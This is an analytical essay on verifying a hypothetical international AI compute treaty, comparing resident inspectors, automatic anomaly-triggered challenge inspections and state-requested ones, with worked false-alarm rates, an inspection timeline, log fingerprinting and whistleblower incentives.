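### Inspectors who stay on the site

Starting under the INF Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, begins with this case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites a domestic example, the requirement that every American nuclear power plant have two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

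The institute suggests something similar for AI companies. After an agreement, a company like OpenAI would only build products with existing models, and the United States and China would each place a few auditors inside to make sure it did. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A wanted to go further, with Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. This amounts to inspecting the whole laboratory, including what its staff are working on, not only its chips.

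Resident inspectors need no trigger because they are already on site when an alarm goes off, and their presence doesn't imply that anyone is under suspicion. They can also notice things that no sensor records, such as a team that has stopped coming to meetings. The institute believes there are few critical researchers, and its author guesses that without the top 500, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. A few hundred auditors could keep in regular contact with 500 people.

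Votkinsk was easier to monitor, though, because inspectors had one gate to watch and one kind of large object to look for, whereas someone can memorize a new training method and leave a laboratory with it. The Votkinsk example fits chip factories much better. For these, the institute proposes video cameras and spot checks in which inspectors count components at each stage of production and confirm that defective ones are destroyed.

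Another commenter objected that if each country's researchers worked in the other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm as soon as someone discovered it. Either could then run it secretly on a modest number of chips. The first reader replied that it would still be better for two governments to have such an algorithm than for everyone to have it, but accepted that it would be very bad news. The deal could survive only if both governments feared the technology enough not to use it. Auditors who see the workload but not the method would reduce this risk, but would find it harder to recognise forbidden research.

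Pay may make it hard to recruit inspectors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Two resident inspectors at each of the roughly 500 data centres above 10 MW would cost at most $130 million a year at inspectors' pay, and $500 million to $3 billion at engineers' pay. Governments could afford even the higher figure. A more serious risk is that inspectors on the lower salary will hope to be hired by the company they are monitoring.

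### Triggers that no government has to pull

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many parties used inspectors from an international institution in 47% of cases, about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. Institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as much.

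From this they conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. It would constantly monitor power grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and any data companies volunteer. It would inspect sites on a routine schedule, at the request of member states, or in response to anomalies. Their most original suggestion is that certain compute anomalies should automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no state has to make an accusation. The database gives only limited support for such an institution, because it records what treaties provided for, not how well those provisions worked.

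| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a warning | Undeclared cluster, unapproved training, missing chips, intelligence | Missing chips and other discrepancies that either country notices | Anomaly in power, export or cloud data |
| Who orders an inspection | Coalition authorities under a council led by the United States and China | Each country checks the others | A rule; also member states or a schedule |
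| Time to access | None at monitored sites, where inspectors have continuous access | None at chip makers, where auditors are present | Unspecified |
| Evidence for enforcement | Failure to verify, for a power-off; leaders' own judgement, for force | Each government's own judgement | Unspecified |
| If a party refuses | Sanctions, up to destruction of AI infrastructure | "Mutually assured compute destruction" | Unspecified |
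| Main open question | What counts as restricted research | How large a covert project could be | How sensitive to make the triggers |

The argument for automatic triggers has three premises, and they are not equally strong.

States may hesitate to accuse each other, which would explain why challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have gone unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the protection that great powers give to violators. That can't be the whole explanation, because members haven't challenged states without that protection either. Reluctance to accuse publicly isn't always the obstacle, since the United States has accused Russia and Iran without demanding an inspection. A rule that triggers inspections automatically could therefore help even when governments are willing to accuse.

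The second premise, that a rule removes the hesitation, holds for the request itself. An operator whose power use has crossed a published threshold can't complain that an enemy has singled him out, and a government that would never accuse an ally can let the rule trigger the request. But governments would argue about where to set the threshold, and those with the most to hide would want it high. Violators won't volunteer telemetry, and states, which control much of the data, can withhold figures from their power grids, so a workable rule would have to treat missing data as an anomaly too. If a state refuses to admit the inspectors, someone would still have to decide how to respond.

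When governments are reluctant, an agency's staff can also demand an inspection without an automatic rule, as the IAEA's Director General did in North Korea. Staff with this power can weigh evidence that no rule foresaw, but they can be pressured, and the agency's restraint in Syria shows that officials hesitate as governments do.

The third premise is that inspections are cheap enough for false alarms to be tolerable. Suppose an inspectorate reviews 500 large data centres every week, and one violation occurs among them each year.

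| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging the violation | 90% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate per site and week | 1% | 0.01% |
| False alarms a year | 260 | 2.6 |
| Probability that an alarm is a violation | 0.3% | 16% |

Staffing is feasible in either case. If five inspectors spend four days on each visit, 260 visits take 5,200 working days, or about a year's work for 26 full-time inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year. An innocent data centre would receive a needless visit roughly every two years, no more often than under a modest system of routine inspections.

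The main risk of an inspection is that it leaks sensitive information, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own proposal. With the values in the first example of the decision rule, the threshold for inspecting is 9%, and only the strict trigger justifies a visit. Someone who thinks a covert project would do a thousand times as much harm as a wasted visit would use the sensitive trigger. So the premise holds for money, but for secrets it depends on how well managed access works and how much one fears the violation.

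### Objections to an automatic rule

Violators can plan around a published rule. If the trigger is a 5% difference between the declared and actual use of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can divert nearly 5,000 chips without triggering an inspection, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. The inspectorate can counter this by adding up small differences over several months and by making some visits at random. It could also keep the exact threshold secret, but then an accused state could not check whether it had been crossed. Depositing a sealed copy of the threshold beforehand and opening it after each inspection would solve most of that problem.

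Companies will object that a rival could set off false alarms to get inspectors into their buildings. A rival might do this by tampering with grid data or filing false export records. The risk is lower if a trigger requires two kinds of data from different suppliers, but this also makes it easier for a violator to avoid inspection.

The risk of overloading inspectors is a fair objection to the sensitive trigger but a weak one to the strict trigger. Inspectors facing 260 alarms may start to treat them as a formality, like plutonium-plant operators who learn to ignore theirs. A sensible compromise is to automate easy steps at a low threshold and demanding ones at a high threshold. Any anomaly could automatically trigger a question to the operator and a freeze on the site's records, while only a strong or unexplained one would trigger an inspection.

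The most fundamental objection is that anomalies need human judgement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin has no civilian use. The same chips, however, can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Experts may disagree about that even when they have all the facts. In one episode of *AI 2040*, researchers find a way for models to keep learning after release. The Chinese regulators think it is fine, but the American regulators are convinced that it is dangerous.

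No automatic rule could settle such a dispute, but the rule only has to determine whether inspectors should go. For that, it can use quantities that instruments can measure, such as the number of chips, electricity use and FLOP. Inspectors can make the judgement afterwards, when they know more. This approach works when the prohibition is about quantities, but not for restricted research, where inspectors would not know what to count.

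Triggers would also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so the technical staff would need authority to adjust the thresholds without amending the treaty. Each adjustment would give governments another chance to interfere.

### One anomaly under two rules

Suppose an operator has declared that its data centre, with 20,000 H100-equivalents, serves customers. On day 0 the operator secretly starts a 60-day training run, which would use about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On day 3 the monitoring network detects that power use and traffic between the chips no longer match the declaration.

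Under the state-request rule in this example, a foreign government takes three weeks to study the data and consult its allies before it asks for an explanation. The answer arrives after 10 days, the deadline under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the government takes another week to decide on an inspection. Under the automatic rule, the operator is questioned at once and has three days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors get access within 24 hours. All these delays except the 10 days are invented.

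| Step | State-request rule | Automatic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Request for clarification | Day 24 | Day 3 |
| Answer | Day 34 | Day 6 |
| Order to inspect | Day 41 | Day 6 |
| Inspectors enter | Day 46 | Day 7 |
| Inspectors leave | Day 50 | Day 11 |
| Report | Day 57 | Day 18 |
| Formal finding by the governing council | Day 71 | Day 32 |

The automatic rule produces a finding 28 days before the run would end, while the state-request rule produces one 11 days after it. The foreign government's two periods of deliberation account for 28 of the 39 days between the findings. The other 11 come from shorter deadlines for answering and for access, which a treaty could adopt without any automatic trigger. The shorter deadlines alone would move the state-request finding up to day 60, the last day of the run.

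Neither rule prevents a run from exceeding the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. With 20,000 chips, the run passes that limit after about 35 hours, before the monitors have noticed anything. The finding can only restrict how far beyond the limit the violator goes.

If the operator keeps inspectors out on day 7, the automatic rule achieves little by itself, and the dispute goes to the governing council. If refusal automatically led to a power-off, the run would stop with less than 12% of the computation done. But the operator may be innocent and protecting a customer's secrets. In that case, at the $2 an hour per chip used earlier for the cost of a pause, switching off 20,000 chips from day 7 until the council meets on day 32 would cost $24 million. That cost would give innocent operators a strong reason to let inspectors in, and the council a reason to meet sooner.

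If a software update caused the anomaly, a convincing explanation would probably end the matter on day 6 under the automatic rule. If the explanation was unconvincing, inspectors would spend four days finding nothing. Under the state-request rule, the operator would avoid a visit if no government pursued the case, but a real violation would also be missed if no government pursued it.

### How to shorten the time to proof

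Under the automatic rule, 29 days pass between the anomaly and the finding. The report and the council's deliberation take up 21 of them, which faster inspectors could do little to shorten. Resident inspectors who examined the alarm on the day it occurred would move the finding from day 32 to day 28. To save more time, governments would have to agree beforehand which facts count as a violation, such as an unapproved run above the limit, so that the council only has to confirm those facts. Alternatively, they could keep the chips idle while the council deliberates.

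Preserved logs make slow access less harmful, because inspectors can use complete records to reconstruct what happened in the weeks before they arrived. Without logs, a violator under the state-request rule could stop the run on day 45 and show inspectors only chips serving customers. To protect trade secrets, the operator could keep the logs on site and send the inspectorate a short digital fingerprint of each day's file. If the operator later changed a file, its fingerprint would no longer match.

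A fingerprint doesn't show that the log was true in the first place. To check that, inspectors can rerun a random sample of the recorded work and compare the results. If 2% of the entries are false and inspectors rerun 100 entries, the chance of catching at least one false entry is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Undeclared chips will have no records to check, so this helps only at known sites.

Pre-agreed access has the same limitation. For each declared data centre, the operator and the inspectorate can agree in advance which rooms are sensitive, what inspectors may connect to the machines and who lets them in at night. This avoids arguments when inspectors arrive. In the example, it could account for most of the difference between five days' notice and one. It also costs almost nothing, so there seems to be little reason to leave it out.

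A channel for clarification can resolve innocent anomalies without a visit. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026. If such a channel also carried questions about suspicious computing, a phone call could settle a false alarm. Answers would need a deadline, or a violator could respond to every question with another one, as Russia did in the Navalny case. A guilty operator would also learn from a question which site has attracted attention, and could use the time before a visit to clean it up, as Iran did. The inspectorate should therefore secure the logs before anyone asks.

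Most of these measures are useless for hidden sites, where inspectors depend on intelligence and informants. An informant who can name a building and supply a photograph of the racks can save months of searching. Legal protection, a reward or a promise of asylum may make people more willing to come forward. In a covert team of 30, raising each member's chance of reporting the project from 1% to 3% would raise the chance of at least one report from 26% to 60%.

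A government that runs a covert project will not protect the people who expose it, even if a treaty requires every member to protect whistleblowers. Another country has to promise that protection and extend it to the informant's family. Even then, the tip is only a warning, because an enemy could have invented it, as someone forged the Niger documents. Inspectors still have to get into the building to check.

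Two kinds of provision in arms treaties would also help with hidden sites. The database used by Andersson Sundén and colleagues contains ten provisions that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation, and seven that forbid concealment, all in two-party treaties. If a compute agreement included both kinds, covering the cooling equipment of a suspicious building would be a violation visible from orbit, and other states could demand access to the building without first showing that it held chips.
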